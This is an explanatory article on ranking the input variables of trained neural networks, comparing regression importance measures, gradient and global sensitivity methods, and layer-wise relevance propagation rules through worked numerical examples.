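# Sensitivity analysis and relevance propagation for ranking the input variables of a trained neural network

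## What is being ranked when a network's inputs are ranked?

A neural network trained on a table of data turns the values in one row into a prediction, but analysts cannot tell which columns matter most by looking at the many fitted numbers inside it. Sensitivity analysis and relevance propagation are two families of attribution methods, which score each input variable for its part in the network's output. Sensitivity analysis scores an input by how much the output changes when that input changes. Relevance propagation passes the output value back through the network and assigns each input a share of it. Analysts use both to rank variables by importance.

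The two lists often disagree, partly because "importance" has several meanings even in an ordinary linear regression, where anyone can check the numbers by hand.

### The parts of a network

In tabular data, each row is a case (a patient, a loan, a worker) and each column is a variable that means the same thing in every row. This consistent meaning is why it makes sense to rank the columns. Pixels in photographs lack it, since the same pixel may fall on a face in one picture and on sky in the next.

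A feed-forward network sends a row through a sequence of layers. Each layer, as Montavon, Samek and Müller (2018), in *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks*, describe it, is made of neurons that receive the values of the layer before and do a simple computation on them. A neuron multiplies every incoming value by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and puts the total through an activation function g:

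neuron value = g(w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + bias)

A common choice for g is ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero, so ReLU(2.6) is 2.6 and ReLU(−1.3) is 0. Neurons between the inputs and the output are called hidden neurons. Without an activation function, the layers would reduce to a single weighted sum; ReLU lets the network fit nonlinear relationships in the data. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the predictions fit the data, and attribution begins after training, when the weights are fixed.

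The gradient lists the slope of the output with respect to each input. Each slope is the change in the output per unit change in that input, for a very small change with the other inputs held fixed. In a ReLU network, the slopes stay constant as long as the same neurons are on, and jump when one switches on or off.

For a regression task, the output to explain is the predicted number. For a classifier, it is usually the logit, the output for a class before conversion into a probability. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines the explained output this way. With two classes, the conversion is p = 1/(1 + e^(−logit)). Raising the logit from 0 to 2 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, or 38 percentage points, but raising it from 2 to 4 raises the probability only from 0.88 to 0.98, or 10 points. Contributions that add up on the logit scale therefore do not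 add up on the probability scale.

### Four meanings of importance in a linear model

Koenen and Wright (2024) point out in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* that a linear model is, in principle, a network with a single layer and no nonlinear activation. Its prediction is a constant plus the sum of b·x over all the variables, where b is a variable's coefficient and x is its value.

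Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) give a two-variable example in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. Capital in ten years is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. Someone with a spare dollar should put it in the second, whose coefficient is almost ten times larger. But if the investor has already put $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for $10,000. Ranking the investments by coefficient and by contribution gives opposite orders, and both are valid.

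With a whole table of cases, we can compute two more quantities. One is the contribution relative to the average, b·(x − mean), which compares this row with a typical row instead of with zero. The other is the coefficient times the variable's standard deviation (SD), which measures how much the variable moves predictions across the table.

A real regression shows how far the four can drift apart. scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a tutorial from the makers of a widely used Python library, fits a linear model to the wages of 534 people in a 1985 US survey. The first person in the table has 8 years of education, 21 years of work experience and is 35 years old. The averages are about 13, 18 and 37. Combining the tutorial's coefficients with the means and standard deviations of the full table gives:

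| Variable | b | b·x, first person | b·(x − mean), first person | b·SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.055 | 0.438 | −0.275 | 0.143 |
| Experience | 0.035 | 0.735 | 0.111 | 0.433 |
| Age | −0.031 | −1.080 | 0.057 | −0.362 |
| Order by size | education, experience, age | age, experience, education | education, experience, age | experience, age, education |

(The model predicts the base-10 logarithm of the hourly wage, so 0.055 per year of education means a wage about 13% higher. The tutorial's commentary reads the coefficients as dollars per hour, which overlooks the logarithm.)

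The three variables in this one model can be ranked in three different orders, and education comes first or last depending on the column. The coefficient and the contribution relative to the average happen to give the same order for this person. For the second person in the table, who is 57 and has 42 years of experience, the contributions relative to the average rank experience first, then age, then education.

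The raw coefficient also depends on the input's units. Rousseeuw (2024), in *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot*, opens with a formula that predicts a car's horsepower as 2.466 times top speed, minus 13.13 times length, plus 0.063 times engine displacement, minus a constant. Length has by far the largest coefficient because it is measured in metres. In millimetres its coefficient would be about 0.013, the smallest of the three, and every prediction would stay the same. The other three quantities stay the same when an input is rescaled, but the plain contribution b·x still depends on where the scale puts its zero, so switching a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes it.

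Standardising the inputs means subtracting each variable's mean and dividing by its standard deviation before fitting. This removes two of the four distinctions, because the new coefficient equals the old b·SD and the new b·x equals the old b·(x − mean). Many analysts standardise routinely and may never notice that they have chosen among the four. Rousseeuw objects that standardising does not work for a categorical variable such as fuel type, which has no natural standard deviation. He instead computes each variable's term in the prediction, including those for categorical variables, and ranks the variables by the standard deviation of their terms.

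Statisticians have not agreed on which of these is right. In *Variable importance in regression models*, Grömping (2015) recounts how the political scientist Christopher Achen distinguished three kinds of importance. The coefficient measures a variable's theoretical importance, the coefficient times the variable's mean measures its contribution to the average level of the outcome, and the standardised coefficient measures its contribution to the outcome's spread. Achen thought the last was usually the least interesting, and complained that everyone reported it anyway.

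### One row or the whole table, with or without a sign

The contributions b·x and b·(x − mean) belong to one row, and such scores are local. A global ranking orders the variables over the whole data set. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) draws the line in the same place for linear regression, with the coefficient as the global attribution and the coefficient times the input as the local one. (Ancona and colleagues use the same two words differently: they call the slope "local" and the contribution "global", even though both can describe a single row.)

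A variable can rank first globally and still have a score near zero in a given row. Experience has the largest b·SD in the wage model, but its contribution relative to the average is only 0.006 for a person with 18 years of experience, because that is almost exactly the average. Koenen and Wright conclude that the order of the scores within one row is a poor guide to which variable is more important overall.

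Local scores can be turned into global ones by averaging their absolute values. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) does this for a linear model using Shapley values, a game-theoretic division of the prediction. Each variable's Shapley value in this case is b·(x − mean), and the averaged scores are proportional to b·SD. The proportionality is exact if the variables' distributions have the same shape, such as bell curves of different widths. Networks have no such simple relationship, and how to average becomes a separate choice.

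Most rankings also drop the sign of each score, which shows whether the variable pushed the output up or down, and keep only the size. The sign depends on the baseline, the reference input against which a method measures the contribution. In the table above, age lowers the first person's prediction by 1.08 if the baseline is someone aged zero, but raises it by 0.06 if the baseline is the average person, who is two years older than the first person.

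A variable can have a large effect on a network's output without having an overall direction of effect. *φ-Table* (2025) gives the example of a variable that enters the model only through its square. If its values lie symmetrically around zero, the variable raises the output at both extremes, so its average unsigned score may be the largest in the model while its overall upward or downward trend is zero. Discarding signs also hides differences between methods. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, tested several attribution methods on a ReLU network that forecasts a small chaotic system, and found that the families of methods differed most sharply in the signs of their scores.

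### The model and the world

All of these numbers describe a fitted formula, but they do not necessarily describe wages or cars. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach, 2022) sorts importance scores by whether they are local or global and by whether they explain the model or the data. It classes relevance propagation as a local score that explains the model. The paper mentions a table that lists height in both centimetres and inches. If a model uses only one of these columns, an accurate score for the model gives the other column zero, although both carry the same information about the world.

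The wage model has a subtler version of this problem. In each of the five rows that the tutorial prints, age equals years of education plus years of experience plus six. The negative coefficient for age describes how the prediction changes when a person gets older without gaining education or experience, and the data contain hardly anyone like that. When scikit-learn refitted the model on different parts of the table, the coefficient for age was sometimes negative and sometimes positive, and the coefficient for experience had the opposite sign each time.

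Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, discuss several definitions of an unimportant variable, which need not agree. A variable may be called unimportant if the fitted function does not depend on it, if it carries no information about the outcome beyond what the other variables carry, if leaving it out does not reduce accuracy, or if changing it in reality does not change the outcome. Sensitivity and relevance scores are computed from the fitted function, so they bear most directly on the first definition. Researchers often go on to draw conclusions about the others. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 papers that used two popular explanation methods and judged that about 42.5% treated explanations of a model as evidence about the data.

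### Comparing two rankings

Scores from different methods come in different units, so comparisons between methods usually use the order of the variables. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who work with such methods, and 24 said that raw scores from different methods are not directly comparable. They wanted the methods to agree on the top variables, their order and their signs.

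Rank correlation condenses the agreement between two complete orders into one number, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for exact reversal. Spearman's version uses the differences d between a variable's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6·(sum of d²) / (n·(n² − 1)), for n variables

Kendall's version counts the pairs of variables that the two lists order the same way, subtracts the number they order differently, and divides by the total number of pairs. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) prefers Kendall's for single explanations because it is more sensitive to local swaps.

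Top-k overlap compares only the k highest-ranked variables in each list. Krishna and colleagues rank variables by absolute score, count those that appear in both top-k sets, and divide by k. Others divide by the number of variables that appear in either set, which gives lower figures for partial agreement.

In the wage model, the orders by b and by b·x are exact reversals, with a Spearman correlation of −1, yet their top-2 overlap is one half because experience is in the middle of both. The orders by b·x and by b·SD have the same top two, so their overlap is perfect, but their correlation is only 0.5. With three variables, any two top-2 sets must share at least one member, so overlap overstates the methods' agreement in small tables. Overlap and correlation can also disagree in longer lists. *MCIR* (2026) notes that the leading set can stay intact while lower-ranked variables change places,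 which leaves the overlap high and the rank correlation low.

### A small network to work through

A network with three inputs, two hidden neurons and no biases is enough to show how the methods for neural networks differ:

h1 = ReLU(3·x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x3)

f = h1 + h2

Row A has x1 = 0.2, x2 = 2 and x3 = 1. The first hidden neuron receives 3·0.2 + 2 = 2.6 and the second receives 2 − 1 = 1. Both totals are positive, so ReLU does not change them, and the output is f = 2.6 + 1 = 3.6.

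It is not obvious which input should rank first. x1 has the largest weight in the network but the smallest value in this row. x2 feeds both neurons with modest weights. x3 has a negative weight, and in any row where it exceeds x2, the second neuron outputs zero and the network's output is h1 alone.

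## How does sensitivity analysis score an input?

The simplest sensitivity score is the slope of the output with respect to an input, or the partial derivative ∂f/∂x. A network is a chain of simple steps, so the chain rule gives this slope exactly. One multiplies the slopes along each path from the input to the output, then adds the products.

Each step contributes either a weight or the slope of an activation function. The slope of ReLU is 1 for a neuron whose total is positive and 0 for a neuron whose total is negative. In Row A of the example network (x1 = 0.2, x2 = 2, x3 = 1), both hidden neurons are on and both feed the output with weight 1, which leaves only the weights on the inputs:

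∂f/∂x1 = 3

∂f/∂x2 = 1 + 1 = 2

∂f/∂x3 = −1

The gradient is therefore (3, 2, −1). We can check the first component by raising x1 by 0.1. The first hidden neuron becomes 3·0.3 + 2 = 2.9, and the output rises from 3.6 to 3.9. This increase of 0.3 is three times the change in x1.

The slope becomes unreliable when a step is large enough to switch a neuron on or off. Going by the slope, raising x3 from 1 to 3 should lower the output by 2. But the second neuron reaches zero when x3 reaches 2, so the output falls by only 1, to 2.6. With x3 at 3, the gradient is (3, 1, 0), so x3 scores zero even though moving it back to 1 would raise the output.

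Many analysts square the slopes. Row A then has scores of 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 14, the squared length of the gradient, giving shares of 64%, 29% and 7%. Squaring keeps the order, removes the signs and widens the gaps. The percentages are shares of the function's steepness at Row A, so they do not mean that x1 accounts for 64% of the predicted 3.6.

### Slopes over many rows

Researchers were already studying such slopes in the 1990s, though not always to rank inputs. In *Use of some sensitivity criteria for choosing networks with good generalization ability*, Dimopoulos, Bourret and Lek (1995) wanted to pick the network that would predict best on new cases. They showed that how well a network predicts new cases is related to how much its output changes when its inputs change slightly.

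Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2022), in *NeuralSens*, list that paper as the earliest of several behind the "partial derivatives method", which their package implements for the statistical language R. NeuralSens computes the slope for every input in every row. It then summarises the N slopes s of each input in three numbers:

mean = (sum of s) / N

standard deviation (SD) = the spread of s around that mean

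root mean square = √((sum of s²) / N)

(The package's name for the last one is "mean squared sensitivity", although the formula takes a square root.)

Pizarroso and colleagues illustrate the three with simulated data. The outcome is Y = X1² − 0.5·X2 plus a little noise, X3 plays no part, and all three inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and SD 1. A network with ten hidden neurons gave these results:

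| Input | Mean slope | SD of slopes | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | −0.005 | 1.945 | 1.945 |
| X2 | −0.486 | 0.067 | 0.490 |
| X3 | −0.003 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

The true slope for X1 is 2·X1, which averages zero with an SD of 2, and the true slope for X2 is −0.5 everywhere, so the network learned the formula well. Ranking by the mean would put X1 far below X2 because X1's positive and negative slopes cancel. Ranking by the root mean square puts X1 first because the square of this score is the squared mean plus the squared SD, so slopes of opposite sign don't cancel.

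The mean gives the average direction of the effect, and the SD shows whether the effect is the same everywhere. If both are near zero, the network hardly uses the input. A mean clearly different from zero with an SD near zero suggests a linear effect. Pizarroso and colleagues read a large SD as a sign of a nonlinear effect, but it can also come from an interaction, where the slope for one input depends on the value of another. In f = x1·x2, the effect of x1 is linear for any fixed x2, but its slope varies from row to row with x2. They also acknowledge that it is not trivial to decide when an SD is close enough to zero.

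Slopes can cancel in real data too. In one model of daily electricity demand in Madrid, the slope for temperature is positive in summer, when people run air conditioners, and negative in winter, when they heat their homes. Averaging the slope over the year would hide much of temperature's effect.

For a classifier, it matters whether the slopes refer to the logit or the probability p. With two classes, the slope of the probability is the slope of the logit times p·(1 − p). This factor is the same for all inputs, so the order within a row stays the same. But it falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.02 at p = 0.98, so averages of probability slopes depend mostly on the cases about which the network is undecided. (How best to combine rows is a question for later.)

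### Why the units matter

Slopes depend on the units of the inputs, just as regression coefficients do. If x1 in the example network is a length in metres, switching to centimetres reduces its slope from 3 to 0.03 and moves x1 from first place to last. Squaring makes this worse, because the squared score shrinks by a factor of 10,000 instead of 100.

Pizarroso and colleagues therefore advise normalising the inputs. As in a linear model, standardising multiplies each slope by the variable's SD. If the three inputs have SDs of 0.1, 1 and 4, the slopes in Row A change from 3, 2 and −1 to 0.3, 2 and −4, which reverses their ranking by magnitude. x1's share of the squared gradient falls from 64% to less than 1%.

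The raw slopes give a useful ranking only if the inputs have comparable units, as the two investments in dollars did. A network trained on standardised inputs already gives slopes per standard deviation.

### SmoothGrad: averaging over noisy copies

The gradient of a ReLU network jumps where a neuron switches on or off, so two almost identical rows can have quite different scores. In the example network, with x1 = 0.2 and x2 = 2, the gradient is (3, 2, −1) at x3 = 1.99 and (3, 1, 0) at x3 = 2.01.

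Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, noticed such jumps in image classifiers. They moved from one image to another that looked the same to a human and had the same predicted class, and the slopes for a single pixel changed significantly along the way. Their remedy is to make n copies of the input, add random noise to each, and average the gradients:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · sum of the gradients at x + noise

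When noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 is added to many copies of either row above, about half the copies fall on each side of the switch. The smoothed gradient is then about (3, 1.5, −0.5) for both rows, so the jump disappears.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) showed in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* that, with many noisy copies, the SmoothGrad score equals the coefficient from a linear regression of the network's outputs on the noisy inputs. For noise with variance σ², this coefficient is the covariance of the output with the input, divided by σ². The score is thus the average trend in a neighbourhood whose size depends on σ. Agarwal and colleagues also proved a limit on how fast the scores can change between nearby rows, and this limit tightens as σ grows. *GLIME* (2023) shows that the SmoothGrad score approaches the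 plain gradient as σ approaches zero.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports Seo and colleagues' conclusion that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient of the prediction function. I don't see how this fits the formula, which averages the gradient over normally distributed noise, because that is what smoothing a gradient means.

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) points out that SmoothGrad inherits the underlying method's response to a transformation of the inputs, because it leaves that method unchanged. Averaged slopes still depend on the units, for example. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10–20% of the input range worked well and that going beyond 50 copies made little visible difference, but they judged pictures by eye. In a table, using one noise level for all columns makes sense only after the columns are standardised.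 Noise also turns a yes/no column into values such as 0.3 that no case has, and the proofs by Agarwal and colleagues assume continuous inputs.

### Moving an input across its range

Engineers call the use of slopes at a single row local sensitivity analysis. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (Iooss and Lemaître, 2014) describes a second approach, global sensitivity analysis, which developed from the late 1980s, mostly for computer simulations of physical systems. It varies the inputs over their whole ranges. It needs only the model's outputs, so it works for a neural network as well as for a flood simulation.

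In a one-at-a-time profile, the analyst moves one input across its range, holds the others fixed and plots the prediction. In the example network with x1 = 0.2 and x3 = 1, the profile of x2 rises with slope 1 until x2 reaches 1, and with slope 2 after that. With x3 = 3, the slope changes at x2 = 3 instead. The profile therefore depends on the values chosen for the other inputs, and a bad choice can hide an effect completely. For f = x1·x2, the profile of x1 is flat if x2 is held at zero. The profile method for networks repeats the plot with the other inputs at several quantiles. Pizarroso and colleagues object that this may still examine combinations of values that the training data do not contain.

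The Morris method repeats one-at-a-time steps from many random starting points. Each step gives an elementary effect, the change in the output divided by the size Δ of the step:

elementary effect of x_i = (f(with x_i raised by Δ) − f(before)) / Δ

In Row A, moving x3 from 1 to 3 gives an elementary effect of −1/2, compared with a slope of −1. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014) note in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* that the elementary effect approaches the slope as Δ shrinks, and that the large steps of the Morris method can miss features of the function much narrower than Δ.

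Morris originally summarised the effects of each input by their mean and SD. Later users replaced the mean with the mean of the absolute values, μ*, because effects of opposite sign cancel. A large μ* marks an influential input, and a large SD marks a nonlinear effect or an interaction. With d inputs and r repetitions, the method takes r·(d + 1) runs of the model. Iooss and Lemaître applied it to a simple flood model with eight inputs. Five repetitions, or 45 runs, were enough to identify three inputs that had no influence on either the height of the overflow or its cost. The method needs few runs to discard variables, but it does not measure how much of the output's variation each remaining variable explains.

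### Sobol indices: shares of the output's variance

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, answer that question. If the inputs vary independently, the variance of the output splits into parts due to each input alone, parts due to each pair, and so on. The first-order index of an input is the share it explains alone. The total index adds every interaction in which it takes part:

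first-order index = Var(E(f | x_i)) / Var(f)

total index = E(Var(f | all inputs except x_i)) / Var(f)

Var is the variance and E is the average. The first-order index measures how much the output, averaged over all the other inputs, varies as x_i changes. The total index measures how much the output still varies when every input except x_i is fixed.

In the example f = x1 + 2·x2·x3, the three inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The term x1 has variance 1 and the term 2·x2·x3 has variance 4, so f has variance 5.

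| Input | Mean slope | Mean squared slope | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| x2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| x3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.8 |

The first-order index of x2 is zero because x3 is as likely to be positive as negative, so knowing x2 alone does not change the average output. The total index of x2 is 0.8. The total indices add up to 1.8 because the interaction between x2 and x3 is counted once for each of them. x1 would rank first by first-order index and last by total index.

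These indices cannot be read as shares when the inputs are correlated. For f = x1 + x2 with independent inputs of equal variance, both indices are 0.5 for each input. If the correlation between the inputs is 0.9, the same formulas give each input a first-order index of 0.95 and a total index of 0.05. The first-order indices then sum to 1.9, and each total index is smaller than the first-order index it should include. Drawing each column separately avoids this problem but creates cases that do not exist, such as 25-year-olds with 40 years of experience in the wage data, where age equals education plus experience plus six.

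Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, computed Sobol indices for a small network that predicts diabetes from eight variables. The network has ten hidden neurons and reached 82.5% accuracy on 200 test patients. Glucose, body mass index and age had the largest first-order indices. They then retrained the network on those three variables plus insulin, and accuracy was about 80%. With only the other four, it was about 69%.

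With 200 test patients, the gap between 82.5% and 80% could be due to chance, while the drop to 69% is probably real. The result supports the split into a stronger and a weaker half but does not test the order within either half. The inputs' independence is also doubtful, since the number of pregnancies can only increase with age. Miao and Matveev tried samples of 128 to 65,536 points and found that even this small network needed many points to separate the confidence intervals of the indices. They consider the method impractical for large image networks.

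### A bound from the slopes

Slopes are much cheaper. According to Kucherenko and Iooss, algorithmic differentiation in reverse mode, the technique behind the training of neural networks, yields the slopes for all inputs at no more than four to six times the cost of evaluating the function once. An inequality connects them to the total Sobol index:

total index of x_i ≤ C_i · E((∂f/∂x_i)²) / Var(f)

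Kucherenko and Iooss credit this result to Sobol and Kucherenko, who proved it in 2009 for inputs with uniform or normal distributions. The constant C_i depends only on the distribution of x_i. It is (b − a)²/π² for a uniform distribution from a to b, and the variance of x_i for a normal distribution. In *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures* (2012), Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues extended the result to a broad class of continuous distributions.

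The bound follows from a Poincaré inequality. If we fix all inputs except x_i and subtract the output's average along x_i, the remainder averages zero, and its mean square is the numerator of the total index. A function that averages zero cannot stray far from zero if its slope is small, and C_i limits how far.

In the table above, the bounds are 1/5, 4/5 and 4/5, which equal the total indices. In other cases the bound is loose. For the simulated outcome X1² − 0.5·X2 without its noise, the total indices are 0.89 and 0.11, while the bounds are 1.78 and 0.11. The bound of 1.78 is uninformative because a total index cannot exceed 1. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) generalises the bound by weighting squared slopes differently across the input's range, and some weightings give a tighter bound than the original.

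The mean squared slope, multiplied by its constant, is an upper bound on an input's total index. A small bound therefore proves that the input matters little, but a large one doesn't prove that it matters much. Lamboni and colleagues compared rankings by the bound and by the total index on a standard test function with 20 inputs. The input with the largest total index, 0.192, came only fifth by the bound, while the input with the ninth-largest, 0.055, came second. Inputs with almost no influence did have bounds close to zero. Kucherenko and Iooss expect the two rankings to be similar only for linear or nearly linear models. Experiments are needed to show how well slope-based rankings recover a known order in neural networks.

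The proof requires independent inputs, and both the output and its slope must have a finite mean square. If the inputs are correlated, the average squared slope still correctly describes the slopes in the data, but the guarantee about variance no longer holds. The distribution of x_i must also have no gaps. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (Roustant, Barthe and Iooss, 2016) gives the example of an input that is always between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. A function can be flat on both intervals and rise between them, so every observed slope is zero even though the input changes the output. Yes/no inputs are an extreme case. The network's slopes at 0 and 1 may not show how much its predictions differ between the two values, so it is safer to switch the value and compare the outputs directly.

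## How does relevance propagation score an input?

Relevance propagation starts from the predicted 3.6 and divides it among the inputs to show how much came from each, which the slopes in Row A do not measure. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP, the best-known family of rules for doing this. They developed LRP for image classifiers, but it uses only the weights and neuron values, so it works the same way for tabular data.

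1. Run the row forward through the network and store the value of every neuron.
2. Choose the output to explain and set its relevance equal to its value.
3. Split each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed to its total.
4. Add up everything a neuron receives from the layer above, and repeat until the relevance reaches the inputs.

With a classifier, step 2 means choosing the logit of one class, and the scores depend on that choice. Bach and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and scored the same image of a "2" for the class "2" and for the class "6". The lower part of the digit got high positive scores for both classes. For "6", the arc at the top got negative scores large enough to make the whole logit negative.

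Input i contributes its value times its weight, x_i·w_ij, to neuron j. If z_j is the neuron's total before the activation function (bias included) and R_j is its relevance, the basic rule is:

relevance passed from j to i = (x_i·w_ij / z_j) · R_j

In Row A (x1 = 0.2, x2 = 2, x3 = 1), the output of 3.6 is the sum of h1 = 2.6 and h2 = 1, so the two hidden neurons receive relevance scores of 2.6 and 1. h1 is the sum of 0.6 from x1 and 2 from x2, and h2 is the sum of 2 from x2 and −1 from x3.

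| Passed back from | to x1 | to x2 | to x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 (relevance 2.6) | 0.6 | 2 | |
| h2 (relevance 1) | | 2 | −1 |
| Relevance score | 0.6 | 4 | −1 |

Ranked by size, the order is x2, x3, x1, while the slopes gave x1, x2, x3. (Each score here equals the slope times the input's value, as it always does for the basic rule in a ReLU network.)

A neuron that is off has a value of zero, so it receives no relevance and passes none on. With x3 at 3 instead of 1, h2 is off and the scores are (0.6, 2, 0). The relevance score and the slope of x3 are both zero because h2 is off.

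### Conservation, and what breaks it

In Row A, the relevance in each layer adds up to the output's 3.6: 2.6 + 1 in the hidden layer and 0.6 + 4 − 1 at the inputs. Bach and colleagues made this property, called conservation, the defining constraint of LRP. Because of it, an analyst can read the scores as parts of the prediction, which isn't possible with slopes.

However, conservation is a weak test of a ranking. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) gives two absurd schemes that satisfy it. One gives every input an equal share, which for Row A would be (1.2, 1.2, 1.2). The other gives all the relevance to the first input, which would be (3.6, 0, 0). Bach and colleagues acknowledge the problem and describe LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms can satisfy.

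Most trained networks do not even satisfy conservation exactly, because their neurons have biases. Suppose h1 had a bias of 0.4. Its value would be 3 and the output would be 4, but the inputs would still receive 0.6, 4 and −1. The missing 0.4 belongs to the bias. In general, the inputs of a neuron receive this fraction of its relevance:

1 − bias / z_j

With a negative bias, the fraction exceeds 1 and the inputs receive more relevance than the neuron had. Bach and colleagues suggest redistributing the bias's part over the inputs if necessary. This restores the sum but can change the ranking. If h1 had a bias of 1 and x1 and x2 each received half of it, the score of x1 would rise from 0.6 to 1.1 and x1 would move above x3. I would keep the bias's part as a separate item, since it doesn't come from any column of the table.

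Dividing by z_j causes another problem when z_j is close to zero. If x3 in Row A is 1.99, h2 has a total of only 0.01 and a relevance of 0.01, but it passes 2 to x2 and −1.99 to x3. These scores nearly cancel, but each is about 200 times the size of the relevance being divided. In a deep network, this can happen at many layers. Koenen and Wright (2023) warn in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* that the scores can grow until they reach the limits of the computer's number format.

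The epsilon rule adds a small constant ε to the size of the denominator:

relevance passed from j to i = x_i·w_ij / (z_j ± ε) · R_j

The sign in front of ε is the sign of z_j. If its total z_j is positive, a neuron without a bias now passes on only z_j/(z_j + ε) of its relevance, and the rest is lost. With ε = 1, h2 passes on half of its relevance in Row A. When x3 is 1.99, h2 passes on only about 1%, and the large opposing scores shrink to about 0.02 and −0.02.

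Whether this is an improvement depends on what the scores are for. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, value the rule because it removes weak or contradictory contributions and leaves a cleaner picture. But an analyst looking for inputs that offset each other would lose the information that x2 raises h2 by 2 while x3 lowers it by 1.99.

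### Other ways to split a neuron's relevance

Three more rules change how a neuron's relevance is divided. In the formulas below, a superscript plus means that negative numbers are replaced with zero, a superscript minus means that positive numbers are replaced with zero, and each sum runs over all the inputs of neuron j. Some versions also include the bias in the denominators.

**Alpha-beta rule:** ( α·(x_i·w_ij)⁺ / sum of (x·w)⁺ − β·(x_i·w_ij)⁻ / sum of (x·w)⁻ ) · R_j, with α − β = 1

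**Gamma rule:** x_i·(w_ij + γ·w_ij⁺) / sum of x·(w + γ·w⁺) · R_j

**Squared-weight rule:** w_ij² / sum of w² · R_j

The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative contributions separately, so they cannot cancel in the denominator. With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions count. In Row A, h1 has no negative contributions and still passes back 0.6 to x1 and 2 to x2. h2 gives its whole relevance of 1 to x2 and nothing to x3. The scores are (0.6, 3, 0), which also sum to 3.6, but x1 and x3 have swapped places in the ranking. The drawback of this setting is that the scores omit all negative evidence.

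The gamma rule favours positive weights, and the user sets how strongly through the parameter γ. At γ = 0 it is the basic rule, and as γ grows it approaches the positive-only rule. In Row A, x3 receives −1/(1 + 2γ), so x1 overtakes it once γ exceeds one third. The squared-weight rule divides a neuron's relevance without using the input's value.

The next table applies each rule to h1 and h2 and the basic rule to the output.

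| Rule | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum | Order by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.60 | 4.00 | −1.00 | 3.60 | x2, x3, x1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 0.43 | 2.44 | −0.50 | 2.38 | x2, x3, x1 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 0.60 | 3.33 | −0.33 | 3.60 | x2, x1, x3 |
| Positive only (α = 1, β = 0) | 0.60 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 3.60 | x2, x1, x3 |
| Squared weight | 2.34 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 3.60 | x1, x2, x3 |

So x1 can rank first, second or last for the same row and the same network. Changing a rule's settings can also change the order. With ε = 3 instead of 1, x1 scores 0.28 and x3 scores −0.25, because a large ε takes proportionally more from h2, whose total is smaller. Others can't reproduce an "LRP ranking" unless the report names the rule and its settings.

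The meaning of a published β in the alpha-beta rule depends on the source's sign convention. Samek and colleagues write the rule as above, with a minus sign and α − β = 1. Bach and colleagues write it with a plus sign and α + β = 1, so their α = 2, β = −1 is the same as α = 2, β = 1 in the other notation. Koenen and Wright's innsight package, which implements these methods in the R language, follows Bach and colleagues. Its default is α = 0.5, so β is also 0.5. With this setting, h2 in Row A passes +0.5 to x2 and +0.5 to x3, even though x3 lowers the output.

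The rule also conserves relevance only if a neuron has contributions of both signs. h1 has no negative contributions, so if the software counts the empty negative part as zero, h1 would pass on half its relevance with α = 0.5 and twice its relevance with α = 2.

### Which rule for which layer

Analysts can use a different rule in each layer, which is the usual advice. Samek and colleagues recommend the epsilon rule for dense layers, where every neuron is connected to every neuron in the previous layer, and the gamma or alpha-beta rule for convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns. For the first layer, they recommend the squared-weight rule if the inputs can be any real number, and a related rule if the inputs have fixed lower and upper limits, as pixels do.

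A typical network for tabular data has only dense layers, and its inputs are standardised, so about half of the values are negative. Following this advice, an analyst would use the squared-weight rule in the first layer and the epsilon rule above it. But for unfamiliar ReLU networks, Samek and colleagues also suggest using the positive-only rule, which has no setting to tune, in every hidden layer by default. These recommendations can lead to different rankings, and both come mainly from experience with images and text.

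The gamma and alpha-beta rules assume that incoming values are positive or zero, which is true of the output of a ReLU layer but not of standardised columns. For a row with x2 = −1 and x3 = −2, the total of h2 is −1 + 2 = 1, so the neuron is on. But with γ = 1, the denominator of the gamma rule is 2·(−1) + 2 = 0, so the rule cannot be computed.

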